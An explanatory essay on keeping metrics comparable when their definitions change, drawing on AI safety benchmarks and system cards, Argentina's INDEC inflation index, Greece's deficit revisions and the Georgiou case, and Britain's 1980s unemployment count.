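# Keeping AI safety metrics comparable and honest when their definitions change

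## What it means to redefine a metric

A metric is a number that someone publishes to show the state of something, together with the rules that produce it. The unemployment rate is a metric, and so is the share of harmful requests that an AI model refuses. Most readers see a metric as a series of values over time, and when the values fall, they assume that what it measures has fallen too. That assumption is reliable only while the rules stay the same. If the producer (the body that calculates and publishes the metric) changes what it counts, the number can change for that reason alone.

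National statistical offices have long dealt with metrics whose definitions change, but the problem is newer in AI safety. Developers, researchers and regulators now publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. They also publish counts of accidents, and the levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. People rely on these figures to decide whether a model is fit for release, and the rules behind them change often.

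### From a concept to a number

"How often models help with serious harm" is a concept that nobody can measure until someone decides which harms are serious, what counts as help, and which models and requests to look at. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The background concept is at the top and includes everything people might have in mind. The next levels are an explicit definition, the instruments that apply it (annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules), and the measurements.

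To measure how much a model's outputs demean social groups, a team first picks the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then chooses observable signs, such as wording that equates a group with an animal or a disease. Annotators count those signs in each output, and the team adds up the counts. Another team might choose other groups, or hire crowdworkers instead of sociolinguists, and reach a different total from the same outputs. A producer can therefore change the number by changing a measurement instrument, even if the wording of its definition stays the same.

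Redefining a metric can change its value substantially. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives the share of harmful single-message requests that the model handled harmlessly. The share was 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation) and 99.53% on the company's consumer site, which uses one. The failure rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference. Both measurements are legitimate, since one describes the bare model and the other describes the product. But a series that switched from the first to the second would show a large safety gain even if neither the model nor the product had changed.

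### Revision, redefinition and falsification

A revision updates a metric's value for a past period under the same definition, because better data arrived or someone found an error. A redefinition changes what the metric counts or how the producer calculates it, so the same facts would give a different number. A producer falsifies a metric when it publishes a number that it could not get by applying its own stated rules to the facts. Argentina's consumer price index after 2007 is the usual example from official statistics.

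If a laboratory decides that partial help with a crime now counts as harmful, it has redefined the metric. If it corrects last year's rate of harmful answers because a software fault miscounted twelve of them, it has made a revision. If its graders found a rate of 8% and it reports 5%, it has falsified the result.

Official statisticians use the word "revision" more broadly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, distinguishes routine revisions, unscheduled ones (mostly corrections of errors) and planned "major revisions", which include changes of concept or definition. The *Revision policy* of Statbel, Belgium's statistics office, makes a similar division and adds that changes of method often lead to breaks in series, points after which values are no longer comparable with earlier ones. The narrower sense is more useful for AI metrics, because correcting an error makes a series more comparable,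 while redefining the metric makes it less comparable unless the producer does extra work.

When a producer redefines a metric without disclosing the change, every figure still follows from some set of rules and none is invented, but a reader who assumes the old rules draws the same wrong conclusion as a reader of falsified data. Outsiders can establish what the producer disclosed, but seldom what it intended.

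### A worked example

A developer might test a model with 1,000 prompts that ask for dangerous help, get 80 harmful answers and publish a rate of 8.0%. It then judges 100 of the prompts ambiguous and removes them. Those prompts had drawn 40 of the 80 harmful answers, so the new rate is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. The published rate has dropped by almost half, although the model has not changed.

Removing the ambiguous prompts may be reasonable. If careful reviewers cannot agree whether a prompt asks for anything dangerous, then "harmful" is an unreliable label for the answer. But the ambiguous prompts had a failure rate of 40%, nine times that of the rest, and borderline requests may be where a model's judgement is weakest. The removal is much easier to trust if the reviewers identified the ambiguous prompts without seeing how any model had answered them.

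Now the developer releases a new model, tests it only on the 900 prompts, and finds 45 harmful answers.

| | Old test (1,000 prompts) | New test (900 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 harmful, 8.0% | 40 harmful, 4.4% |
| New model | not run | 45 harmful, 5.0% |

The new model is slightly worse than the old one on the prompts that both answered, but its 5.0% looks like a clear improvement over the last published figure of 8.0%. Readers can see that it is worse only if the developer published the 4.4%.

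### Why a permanent freeze is no answer

Fixing a metric's rules permanently does not work, because tests can become unreliable. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automated tests to check each model's solutions, became unreliable in several ways at once. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because one of the company's models had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of those 138, most often tests that reject correct code. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A programmer who solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. The benchmark was nearing saturation, the point at which the best models all score so close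 to the highest attainable score that the test can no longer be used to distinguish them.

The problems had also leaked into training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Leaving such a benchmark unchanged preserves its errors, and its scores increasingly reflect what models saw in training. METR, an independent evaluator, has also had to add harder tasks to the set it uses to measure models' "time horizons".

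New kinds of harm are another reason to change a metric. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks the designers already knew, using prepared prompts, and 89% run on fixed data. Two of the 210 look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the counts as indicative. The paper recommends recording the exact version of every prompt, grading model and scoring rubric, while continuing to refine the benchmark as people learn more about harm. A producer can do both by labelling each change as a new version.

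### Four questions to ask of any change

Official statistical agencies already have ways to handle necessary changes to their metrics. The European code of practice, whose relevant clauses appear in the *Guiding Principles* of Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), calls for advance notice of major revisions and changes in methodology. Statbel announces and documents its changes of method. Where it can, it also recalculates the old series or publishes results for an overlap period so that users can join the two series themselves. Eurostat tries to tell users beforehand how large the effect is likely to be.

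For an AI metric, this practice comes down to whether the producer announced the change, justified it, dated it, and measured the same cases under both definitions. The announcement lets readers know to stop comparing old and new figures, the justification can be checked by critics, and the date shows where the break falls. Only measuring the same cases both ways shows how much of a movement came from the change in definition, and this is also the part that costs money. The developer in the worked example would meet all four conditions by publishing 8.0% and 4.4% side by side, with the date and the reason for dropping the 100 prompts. Meeting them would not prove that the new test is better, and a producer can fail to meet them through carelessness as easily as through bad faith.

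### Where a number can change

The producer of a metric can change it at seven points: the definition, the cases sampled, the weights, the scoring rule, the threshold for calling a result safe, the duty to report, and the decision to publish.

Anthropic changed a definition in its September 2026 system card when it replaced its test for influence operations. The earlier test covered fake accounts, simulated grassroots campaigns and networks of bots. The new test generates ten conversations from each of sixteen scenarios and also covers less obvious help, such as debugging code or sorting posts for someone whose deceptive purpose emerges only gradually. The label "influence operations" therefore covers more behaviour than it did in earlier cards.

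Anthropic tightened the scoring rule at the same time. Partial assistance toward a harmful outcome now counts as harmful, even if the model does not complete the request. A model that gave the same answers as before would score worse, so the new rule does not make Anthropic's models look safer. Anthropic announced both changes and described what the new test covers, but it explained less about older models, whose figures differ from those in previous cards. In a note beneath the tables, it attributes the differences to "routine evaluation updates" and gives no further detail, so readers cannot tell whether it corrected an error or changed a rule.

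SWE-bench Verified came from a decision about which cases to sample. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. Epoch AI, an independent research group, bases its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, on the 484 of those problems that it has validated on its own infrastructure. A model that solves 387 of the 484 scores 80.0% there, but it could score anything from 77.4% to 80.6% on the full set, depending on how it did with the other sixteen. Leading models often differ by that much. Epoch AI also upgraded its test setup, the tools and prompts that a model gets, in February 2026, and says so at the top of the page.

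Weights decide how much each case contributes to a total. Yu and colleagues took the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused harmful requests in a published benchmark, and multiplied each failure rate by how often users raise the subject in a large collection of real conversations:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests, and the subject appeared in about 5 of every 10,000 queries. For hate and toxicity, the figures were 95.1% and 14 in 10,000. Multiplying each failure rate by its prevalence gives calibrated frequencies of roughly 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries, so a twofold gap in failure rates becomes a sixfold gap in estimated exposure. The overall failure rate is 3.55% if the two categories are weighted equally and 4.19% if they are weighted by prevalence. Equal weights are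 better for finding the model's weak spots, while prevalence weights are better for estimating what users encounter.

A threshold turns a score into a verdict, and a developer can change the verdict without changing the score. Anthropic tested how well a version of its model without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the result fell within the range the company associates with "Tier 2" of its harmful manipulation threshold. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets of the campaigns were simulated people. This argument is plausible, and the company disclosed it, but the effect on the verdict is similar to raising the threshold after seeing the score. Readers need to know whether the company would have doubted the test as readily if the score had been low.

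Incident counts depend heavily on who must report what. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, collects reports of crashes involving automated driving under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. An amended version took effect on 16 June 2025. A minor crash of a self-driving vehicle now requires a report only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the self-driving vehicle hit the other vehicle. The count therefore no longer includes a stationary robotaxi that another car bumps lightly. Two companies no longer both report the same crash unless they hold different information. NHTSA's charts also now sort crashes by the system engaged at the time rather than the system the vehicle was equipped with.

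NHTSA's official notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that reports of "fender benders" had rarely given the agency anything to act on and that dropping them frees resources for serious crashes. NHTSA announced and dated the change, and it keeps the earlier data in a separate archive. However, it cannot count crashes since the change under both definitions, because it no longer receives the reports that the old count would need. It also does not adjust its counts for miles driven. A drop after June 2025 could come from safer vehicles, less driving or the new rule, and readers cannot tell which from the crash count alone.

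Lastly, a producer can stop reporting a metric. OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores and recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The audit is a strong reason for the change, but OpenAI also competes on these tests, and a competitor that is free to retire a test can do so when its results disappoint. OpenAI checked both benchmarks for leaked material and found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro. But its announcement gives no scores for the same models on both, so readers can't use it to link the old series to the new one.

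### When a safety score rises with capability

A safety score can also mislead while its definition stays fixed, if it rises only because models became more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how common this was. They collected the scores of a few dozen language models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and used principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the models differed most. That direction accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, and each model's position along it served as its capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse.

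The correlation with model capability was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement; 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated positively with capability, while others correlated negatively. More capable models tended to flatter users' opinions more (−66.8%) and to score lower on tests of knowledge useful for weapons, where a higher score means less dangerous knowledge (−81% to −88%).

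The choice of scoring rule alone could determine whether a model appears better calibrated. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Across chat models, it correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error by itself correlated at only 20.1%. A developer could train a more accurate model and report its better Brier score as progress on calibration, even if calibration had barely improved.

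The gains are still real, since people are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the cause. The mistake is to credit safety work for the gains, or to infer that overall danger has fallen, when the same growth in ability brought more knowledge useful for weapons. The correlations also cover only models from 2024 and earlier, and they do not always hold. Claude Fable 5.1 outperforms its predecessor on most capability tests, yet Anthropic measured a lower harmless response rate for it without a system prompt (94.67% against 96.94%).

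By 2026 the link between safety scores and actual harm was still weak. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, so a rude remark and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because researchers have seldom checked how such scores relate to harm people experience.

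## How Argentina's inflation and Greece's deficit were misreported

A safety score can mislead readers without anyone intending it, but in Argentina and Greece, governments had strong reasons to want particular numbers, and their statistics offices were too weak to refuse. INDEC, Argentina's statistics institute, recorded prices far below those in the shops. The Greek office left some spending out of the deficit. Both countries later rebuilt their statistics but ran into political trouble in doing so.

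### Argentina's price index from 2007

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services, with each item weighted by its share of household spending. Inflation is the rise in that cost. By 2007 Argentina's government had financial reasons to want a low inflation figure. Unions cited the figure in wage talks, and many government bonds paid more when it rose. MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008) put debt linked to growth and inflation at almost half of the country's foreign debt.

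The government's intervention in INDEC began with the staff. Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of commerce, demanded the legally confidential names of the shops where INDEC collected prices. Graciela Bevacqua, who had run the price index for ten years, refused to hand them over. Berumen and Beker report in *Argentina. An update on credibility in CPI and other Official Statistics* that the government removed her and installed a political appointee who followed Moreno's instructions regardless of INDEC's established practice. They date her removal to the end of 2007, but former staff marked the first anniversary of the intervention in January 2008, so January 2007 is the better date. Other experienced statisticians lost their posts.

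The new management then changed the prices that went into the index. For some services, INDEC stopped collecting prices itself and accepted figures from the ministries of tourism and health, without explaining how the ministries had calculated them. It filled in other prices by imputation, a normal technique when a price collector finds a shop closed or a product out of stock, but the imputed prices were far from the real ones. In February 2012 the union of state employees at INDEC released figures showing a kilogram of beef at 11.92 pesos and bread at 3.51, when shops charged about 35 and 7.

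In 2008 INDEC introduced a new version of the index that tracked roughly half as many items, and in April of that year it stopped publishing the prices of individual goods and services. INDEC named the formula it said it was using, but a review by the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the institute no longer had the technical competence to apply it. Almost a third of its professional and technical staff had three years' experience or less.

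### How far the figures diverged

INDEC reported inflation of 8.5% for 2007, while a group of displaced staff estimated 22 to 26%. The group had reliable data only up to September, by which time prices had risen 19.1%. Their range assumes that prices rose another 2.4 to 5.8% in the last quarter. Even if prices had stopped rising in October, inflation for the year would have been more than twice the official figure.

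Dismissed employees had a reason to make INDEC look bad, but others reached similar conclusions. Companies and unions used inflation estimates of 15 to 20%, and MercoPress noted that statistics offices in several provinces, including Mendoza, consistently reported higher inflation than Buenos Aires did.

The official figures also stopped being consistent with each other. For 2011, INDEC reported that prices rose 9.5% and wages 29.4%, which would mean the buying power of the average wage grew by about 18% in a year when the economy grew by 8.9%. Real wages can grow faster than output for a while, but employers did not behave as if their real labour costs had risen by almost a fifth.

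Understated inflation also made the poverty figures too low, because a household counts as poor when its income does not cover a basket of necessities, and understated prices made that basket look cheaper than it was. INDEC counted 2.6 million poor people in the second half of 2011, or 6.5% of the population. Berumen and Beker estimated that about 6 million people lived in households that received the state's child benefit. Some of those households were presumably above any reasonable poverty line, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that INDEC's count was too low.

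Next, the government targeted competing inflation estimates. Bevacqua, by then a private consultant, faced lawsuits that put her home at risk. Eleven research firms and consultancies had also been producing their own indexes, and the authorities used a law from the military dictatorship to fine private estimators up to $100,000 each. The firms stopped publishing, but several kept calculating their indexes and gave the results confidentially to members of Congress, who announced the average without naming the firms. In February 2012, *The Economist* replaced INDEC's inflation figures with an index built from online prices.

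The International Monetary Fund, whose members must supply it with accurate economic data, moved more slowly. It noted the problem, set deadlines, and extended them. On 1 February 2013 its board censured Argentina over its inflation and output figures, the first time it had censured any member for inaccurate data. Argentina introduced a new nationwide price index in January 2014, which narrowed the gap. Official inflation for 2014 was still only 23.9%, compared with the average of 38.5% announced in Congress.

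### Suspension and a new index

President Mauricio Macri took office in December 2015 and appointed new management at INDEC. The government declared a statistical emergency, and the institute suspended the price index because it did not trust the series. In the meantime, it referred users to indexes from the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. Bevacqua returned to direct the technical work but left within months after a dispute with the new director about how long the work would take.

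INDEC resumed publication in June 2016 with a figure for May. The IMF lifted its censure that November, and a national index followed in July 2017. Itzcovich (2017), in *The case of INDEC in Argentina*, calls this period a step backwards. He writes that the country went six months without a price index, and that the one that then appeared covered only Greater Buenos Aires and took its weights from a 2004 household survey. Itzcovich was INDEC's technical director from 2009 to 2014 and its director until 2015, so he is judging the people who replaced him, but his facts are right. The new managers chose the old weights because they did not trust the more recent spending survey, which dated from the years whose statistics INDEC now told users to treat with reservation.

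When a statistics agency starts measuring honestly again, its inflation rate becomes accurate, but its price index remains too low. Suppose that official inflation is 10% a year and true inflation is 22%. After seven years, the official index shows that prices have not quite doubled, when they have quadrupled. To correct the index, the agency has to back-cast it, which means recalculating past values under the new method, using real prices from those years. INDEC had few such prices that it could trust. It left the figures for 2007 to 2015 in place with a warning, and economists who need a long series usually fill the gap with the provincial indexes.

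### The postponed update of 2026

The 2004 weights were a reasonable stopgap in 2016, but INDEC was still using them ten years later. It had prepared a replacement based on a 2017–18 household survey and planned to publish the first figures on 10 February 2026. According to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026), the new method had been ready for over a year and INDEC had announced the date months ahead.

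INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February. According to MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026), the economy minister, Luis Caputo, confirmed within hours that the government was postponing the new index until disinflation was "consolidated" and set no new date. Caputo acknowledged that he and President Javier Milei had disagreed with Lavagna about the timing. He called the departure "friendly" and insisted that the government had nothing to hide, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief’s departure* (2026). Pedro Lines, the institute's technical director, took over.

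The new weights matter because they give services a larger share of the basket. If the share of services rises by $\Delta w$ and that of goods falls by the same amount, measured inflation changes by roughly

$$\Delta w \times (\pi_{\text{services}} - \pi_{\text{goods}})$$

where each $\pi$ is the inflation rate of that group. A shift of ten percentage points adds 0.2 points to the monthly figure if services are rising two points faster than goods. If goods are rising faster, the same shift lowers the figure. Under Milei, who cut subsidies, prices for electricity, gas, water and transport had at times risen much faster than those of food and clothing, so the update was likely to raise measured inflation.

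Private estimates support this. *Cuál fue la inflación real con el índice actualizado* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that INDEC put monthly inflation at 2.1% for May 2026, while consultancies that applied the postponed method got 2.3%. Over a full year, those rates compound to about 28% and 31%. The consultancy Qualy estimated that prices had risen 344.3% since December 2023 under the postponed method, 15.5 points more than the official index showed (El Ancasti, *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*). The resulting price level is only 3.6% above the official one, a gap that built up over more than two and a half years.

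Caputo said in February that changing the index made virtually no difference. If so, there was little to gain from stopping the change a week before the new index's release. Officials also argued that changing the method during disinflation would invite speculation about whether the fall in inflation was real. That would be a serious worry if the new index flattered the government, but it was likely to make the government look worse, and publishing both indexes for a year would have addressed the concern either way. A set of questions from Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2026) quotes Caputo explaining that in May 2025, with monthly inflation at 1.5%, the government could expect to be in a better position by January, which means the release date depended on the inflation figure the government expected.

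By September the reason for not updating the index had changed. A government spokesman, Adrián Ravier, admitted that it needed updating but ruled out doing so because an election year was approaching, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*.

The Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina's INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* reports an INDEC employee's remark that it all felt like 2007 again. The motive may well be similar, but in 2007 the government falsified the index, whereas in 2026 it kept an old definition in force because the new one was inconvenient. Critics now object to an outdated basket rather than to invented prices, and they can publish their own estimates, which in 2011 could have brought a heavy fine. The 2016 reforms therefore seem to have held for methods and openness, but they still let ministers decide when a new definition takes effect. An AI developer that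 has a harder safety test ready but keeps reporting the old one while its scores look good is doing much the same as the government did in 2026.

### Four figures for one Greek deficit

A government's deficit is how much more it spends in a year than it takes in. EU rules limit the deficit to 3% of GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year, so a country near the limit benefits from leaving spending out of its reported figures. Greece already had a poor reporting record. In 2004, a review with Eurostat revised its deficits to above 3% for the years used to judge whether it qualified for the euro.

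The deficit for 2009 then quadrupled on paper within about eighteen months.

| Date of figure | 2009 deficit, % of GDP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7 | Government's plan for the year |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | Estimate after a change of government |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First full-year result; Eurostat published it with a reservation |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Result from the new statistical authority; Eurostat accepted it without reservation |

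The first figure was a plan, and the year turned out far worse. According to the European Commission's January 2010 report on Greek deficit and debt statistics, the figure rose to 12.5% because of the recession, overspending in an election year, and accounting decisions. Writers are therefore wrong to present the whole increase as hidden debt coming to light, as they often do. The 2008 deficit is better evidence of misreporting. It was revised from 5.0% to 7.7% in October 2009, after the year had ended, so a recession can't explain the change.

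The Commission found that Greek officials had submitted incorrect data and had not followed accounting rules. It blamed weak methods and an unclear division of responsibilities that left the figures open to political pressure and the electoral cycle.

Several accounting choices made Greece's deficit and debt look smaller than they were. Public hospitals had run up unpaid bills to their suppliers. These bills belonged in the deficit because EU rules count spending when a government incurs it, even if it hasn't paid yet. The accounts of the social security funds showed too large a surplus. State-controlled companies, including the railways, were left out of the government's accounts. Under the EU rules then in force, such a company counted as part of government if its sales covered less than half of its production costs, and the sales of several Greek companies fell far below that level. Counting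 a loss-making railway as part of government adds its losses to the deficit without any new spending. Currency swaps that worked as disguised loans mainly affected the debt.

The new figures were a revision. The EU's definition of the deficit had not changed, but Greece had been misapplying it. A newspaper reader might mistake the revision for a redefinition, since the number now included railways. The statisticians corrected 2006 to 2009 together, so readers could compare the four years.

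### The case against Andreas Georgiou

In March 2010 the Greek parliament replaced the discredited statistics service with an independent authority, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had made his career at the IMF, became its head that summer and produced the November figures, which allowed Greece to keep qualifying for EU and IMF loans. The loans came with severe austerity, and politicians from across the spectrum blamed Georgiou for a crisis whose size he had only measured, according to Amstat News' *ASA, International Community Continue to Decry Georgiou Persecution*. Criminal investigations began in September 2011.

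The main accusation came from Zoi Georganta, an academic and former member of ELSTAT's board, who said that Georgiou had conspired with Eurostat to inflate the deficit and so ease the way for the bailout. A critic could fairly point out that in April 2010 Eurostat had said the open questions might add 0.3 to 0.5 points to the deficit, and the November figure added 1.8. But Eurostat had named those questions before Georgiou took office: the social security surplus, the classification of public bodies, and the swaps. Its staff examined the Greek accounts during 2010 and then accepted the result, so the figure could be a fraud only if Eurostat took part in it.

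Greek judges disagreed about whether Georgiou should stand trial. One appeals council decided, with a single dissent, that he and two colleagues should not, Greek Reporter wrote. Supreme Court prosecutors twice had such decisions annulled. In February 2019 an appeals council cleared Georgiou for the third time, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021).

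A second case was about Georgiou's failure to put the figures to a vote of ELSTAT's board before publishing them, not about whether they were right. Under the European code of practice, the head of a statistics office alone decides on methods and on the content of releases. If a board could vote on a deficit figure, it could reject it. In 2017 a court nevertheless convicted Georgiou of violating official duty and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. In a third case that year, a court found him guilty of "simple slander", a Greek offence that covers true statements if they harm someone's reputation.

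Both convictions have since been overturned. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial on the violation of duty, and that May the Greek Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling that had upheld the slander conviction, according to Amstat News (2023). The Supreme Court agreed to reopen the duty case in 2025, a decision the International Statistical Institute welcomed (ISI, 2025). At a hearing that September, the deputy prosecutor conceded that the convicting court had misread the European code, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025). The Supreme Court annulled the duty conviction in September 2026, fifteen years after the first investigation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

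Greece's fiscal statistics regained credibility long before the official who corrected them regained his reputation. According to Euro2day's *Eurostat*, Eurostat accepted the country's fiscal data again in October 2026 and has had no reservations about them since November 2010. The case also showed any country that had hidden its deficit before 2010 that an official who corrects a figure may suffer more for it than those who got it wrong.

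### Audits and fines in the European Union

Until 2010 Eurostat relied largely on the data governments chose to send it. It could ask questions and publish a reservation about the figures, but it could not examine the underlying accounts. A regulation of July 2010 let its staff make more thorough visits where they saw significant risks, and required member states to give them access to the accounts of central, regional and local government and of the social security funds. This addressed the Greek problem directly, because hospitals and railways record their bills and losses in their own accounts long before these are included in a national total.

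A year later, in December 2011, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gained the power to fine a euro country that misrepresents its deficit or debt on purpose or through serious negligence. The Commission investigates and recommends the amount, up to 0.2% of the country's GDP.

In July 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.93 million for serious negligence, the first fine under the new rule. The regional accounts office in Valencia had for years left about €1.9 billion of the region's health spending out of the accounts, and it kept sending incorrect figures to the national statisticians after the rule took effect. Spain challenged the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2017.

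The fine was less than 1% of the legal maximum, partly because one regional office was at fault and the national authorities had helped clear the matter up. It is hard to know how much a fine of that size deters, and the money came from the national budget rather than from the people who had kept the bills out of the accounts. The audits may deter more, because an official who expects Eurostat to inspect a hospital's ledger has less reason to hide a bill. Neither the fines nor the audits protected Georgiou, whom Greek courts kept trying for years after both powers were in force.

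### Whether any statistical method is neutral

Itzcovich defends INDEC's record from 2007 to 2015 by arguing that no statistical method is politically neutral, so it makes no sense to condemn one for not being neutral. His premise that no method is neutral is more convincing than his defence of INDEC.

A statistics office has to decide what to measure, and that decision favours some policies over others. In 1993 Argentina chose to define poverty by income alone, so the poverty rate would not reflect the harm if a government cut spending on water mains and clinics. In the 1990s, while the peso was fixed to the dollar, the price index included foreign travel and other items priced in dollars, which held measured inflation down. There is also no neutral way to weight the items in a price index. The usual method weights them by total spending, so a rich household counts for more than a poor one.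 Giving every household equal weight would be just as defensible and would produce a different number. When bonds and pensions depend on the index, each of these choices moves money between people. Itzcovich argues that an elected government has a better claim to decide what the country measures than an unelected statistician does.

Much of this is true, and the events of 2026 support it. Neither choice about Argentina's price basket was neutral, because updating it would have hurt the government and keeping the old one helped it.

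But the argument covers choices between reasonable definitions, and INDEC's critics were objecting to inaccurate prices. Beef cost about 35 pesos a kilogram, but INDEC put it at 11.92, which no theory of poverty or household spending can justify. Itzcovich himself says that politicians choose what to measure and statisticians then decide how to measure it, with scientific rigour. INDEC did not meet that standard when it imputed about a third of the market price.

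The size of the discrepancy also counts against him. Qualy's estimate gives a rough idea of how far an honest change of basket can move Argentina's index. Replacing weights from 2004 with weights from 2017–18, when the prices of services and goods were moving far apart, changed the price level by 3.6% over more than two and a half years. In 2007 the gap between INDEC's figure and the displaced staff's lowest estimate was 12% of the price level in a single year. Even the lowest private estimate, 15% inflation, leaves a gap of 6%. Other pairs of baskets might differ by more than the two Qualy compared, but a reasonable choice of weights is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

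Itzcovich replies that INDEC's poverty figures agreed with those of the World Bank and the UN's economic commission for Latin America, and were consistent with falling unemployment. The other bodies' figures are an independent check only if they used price data other than INDEC's. Falling unemployment is real evidence that poverty fell, but it cannot show by how much, and it is weak evidence about food prices.

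Itzcovich has a stronger case when he complains that INDEC changed its poverty method in 2016. The new management had good reasons for the change, but it left readers unable to tell how much poverty had risen or fallen since earlier years. Events before 2016 had already made comparisons much harder. If every index favours somebody, the public needs to see the prices and weights behind the official one and to have rival indexes to compare it with. INDEC had stopped publishing its prices in 2008, and the government that employed Itzcovich had fined people for publishing rival indexes.

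## How unemployment and crime figures were redefined

Anyone with a shopping receipt could show that INDEC's prices were wrong. British unemployment figures in the 1980s and early 1990s were harder to challenge, because officials followed their stated rules and recalculated past figures after every large change. The public still distrusted them, because the rules kept changing and the figure nearly always went down when they did. Waterhouse (1994), in *Statistics chief says jobs count is not believed*, quotes Bill McLennan, then head of the Government Statistical Service, as saying that "nobody believes" the monthly count, though he found no fault with how officials published it.

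### From registering for work to claiming benefit

Until October 1982, Britain's unemployment figure was a count of people who had registered for work at a jobcentre. Anyone who wanted unemployment benefit had to register there and also sign on at a separate benefit office. The government then made registration voluntary to save administrative costs. A count of registrants would have missed everyone who stopped registering, so officials began counting people who claimed benefit.

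The switch from counting people registered for work to counting benefit claimants lowered the unemployment figure by 190,000, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. The new count left out 135,000 people who had registered for work but claimed no benefit. More up-to-date computer records removed another 78,000, and the inclusion of severely disabled people added 23,000. Better records make a count more accurate, but leaving out the 135,000 changed what "unemployed" meant, because a person without a claim could be just as jobless after the October switch as before it. The government explained the change in its monthly *Employment Gazette* and published figures on the new basis back to 1971.

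From then on, any change to the benefit rules could also change the unemployment figure. Central Statistical Office's *Labour Market Trends* (1995) printed the official list of changes since 1979 that were large enough to require a recalculation of past figures:

| Date | Change | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Unemployed people sign on every two weeks instead of every week | +20,000 |
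| November 1981 | Men of 60 and over on long-term benefit no longer have to sign on | −37,000 |
| October 1982 | Count of claimants replaces count of registrants | −190,000 |
| April–June 1983 | More men of 60 and over no longer have to sign on | −162,000 |
| July 1985 | Officials correct records in Northern Ireland | −5,000 |
| March 1986 | Officials compile the count two weeks later, to drop people no longer unemployed | −50,000 |
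| September 1988 | 16- and 17-year-olds lose entitlement to benefit | −90,000 |
| July 1989 | Redundant miners no longer have to sign on | −15,500 |
| February 1994 | Northern Ireland joins the UK computer system | −1,500 |

Each change had a respectable reason. Most of the older men considered themselves retired, and the government guaranteed the teenagers a training place. Officials announced the 1986 change eight weeks before it took effect and explained that the count included about 65,000 people who were no longer unemployed.

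### How many changes there were

The Unemployment Unit, a research body funded by trade unions, counted 31 changes affecting the unemployment figure. A minister told Parliament there had been only two (Hansard, 1988), although the government had listed five in 1986. The minister counted only changes to how officials calculated the figure, not changes to who could claim benefits.

In 1995 officials answered the Unit's list item by item. They distinguished people who left the count only because a rule no longer covered them from people who left for a job or a training place. The first kind makes old and new figures incomparable, while the second is a real fall in unemployment. On that basis officials accepted the nine changes in the table, treating the two exclusions of 1983 as one. They judged ten others too small to matter and dismissed the rest. Some of the dismissals are clearly right.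 One item cancelled out another, and two concerned the unemployment rate, which officials had begun to calculate as a share of a larger workforce without changing the number of unemployed people.

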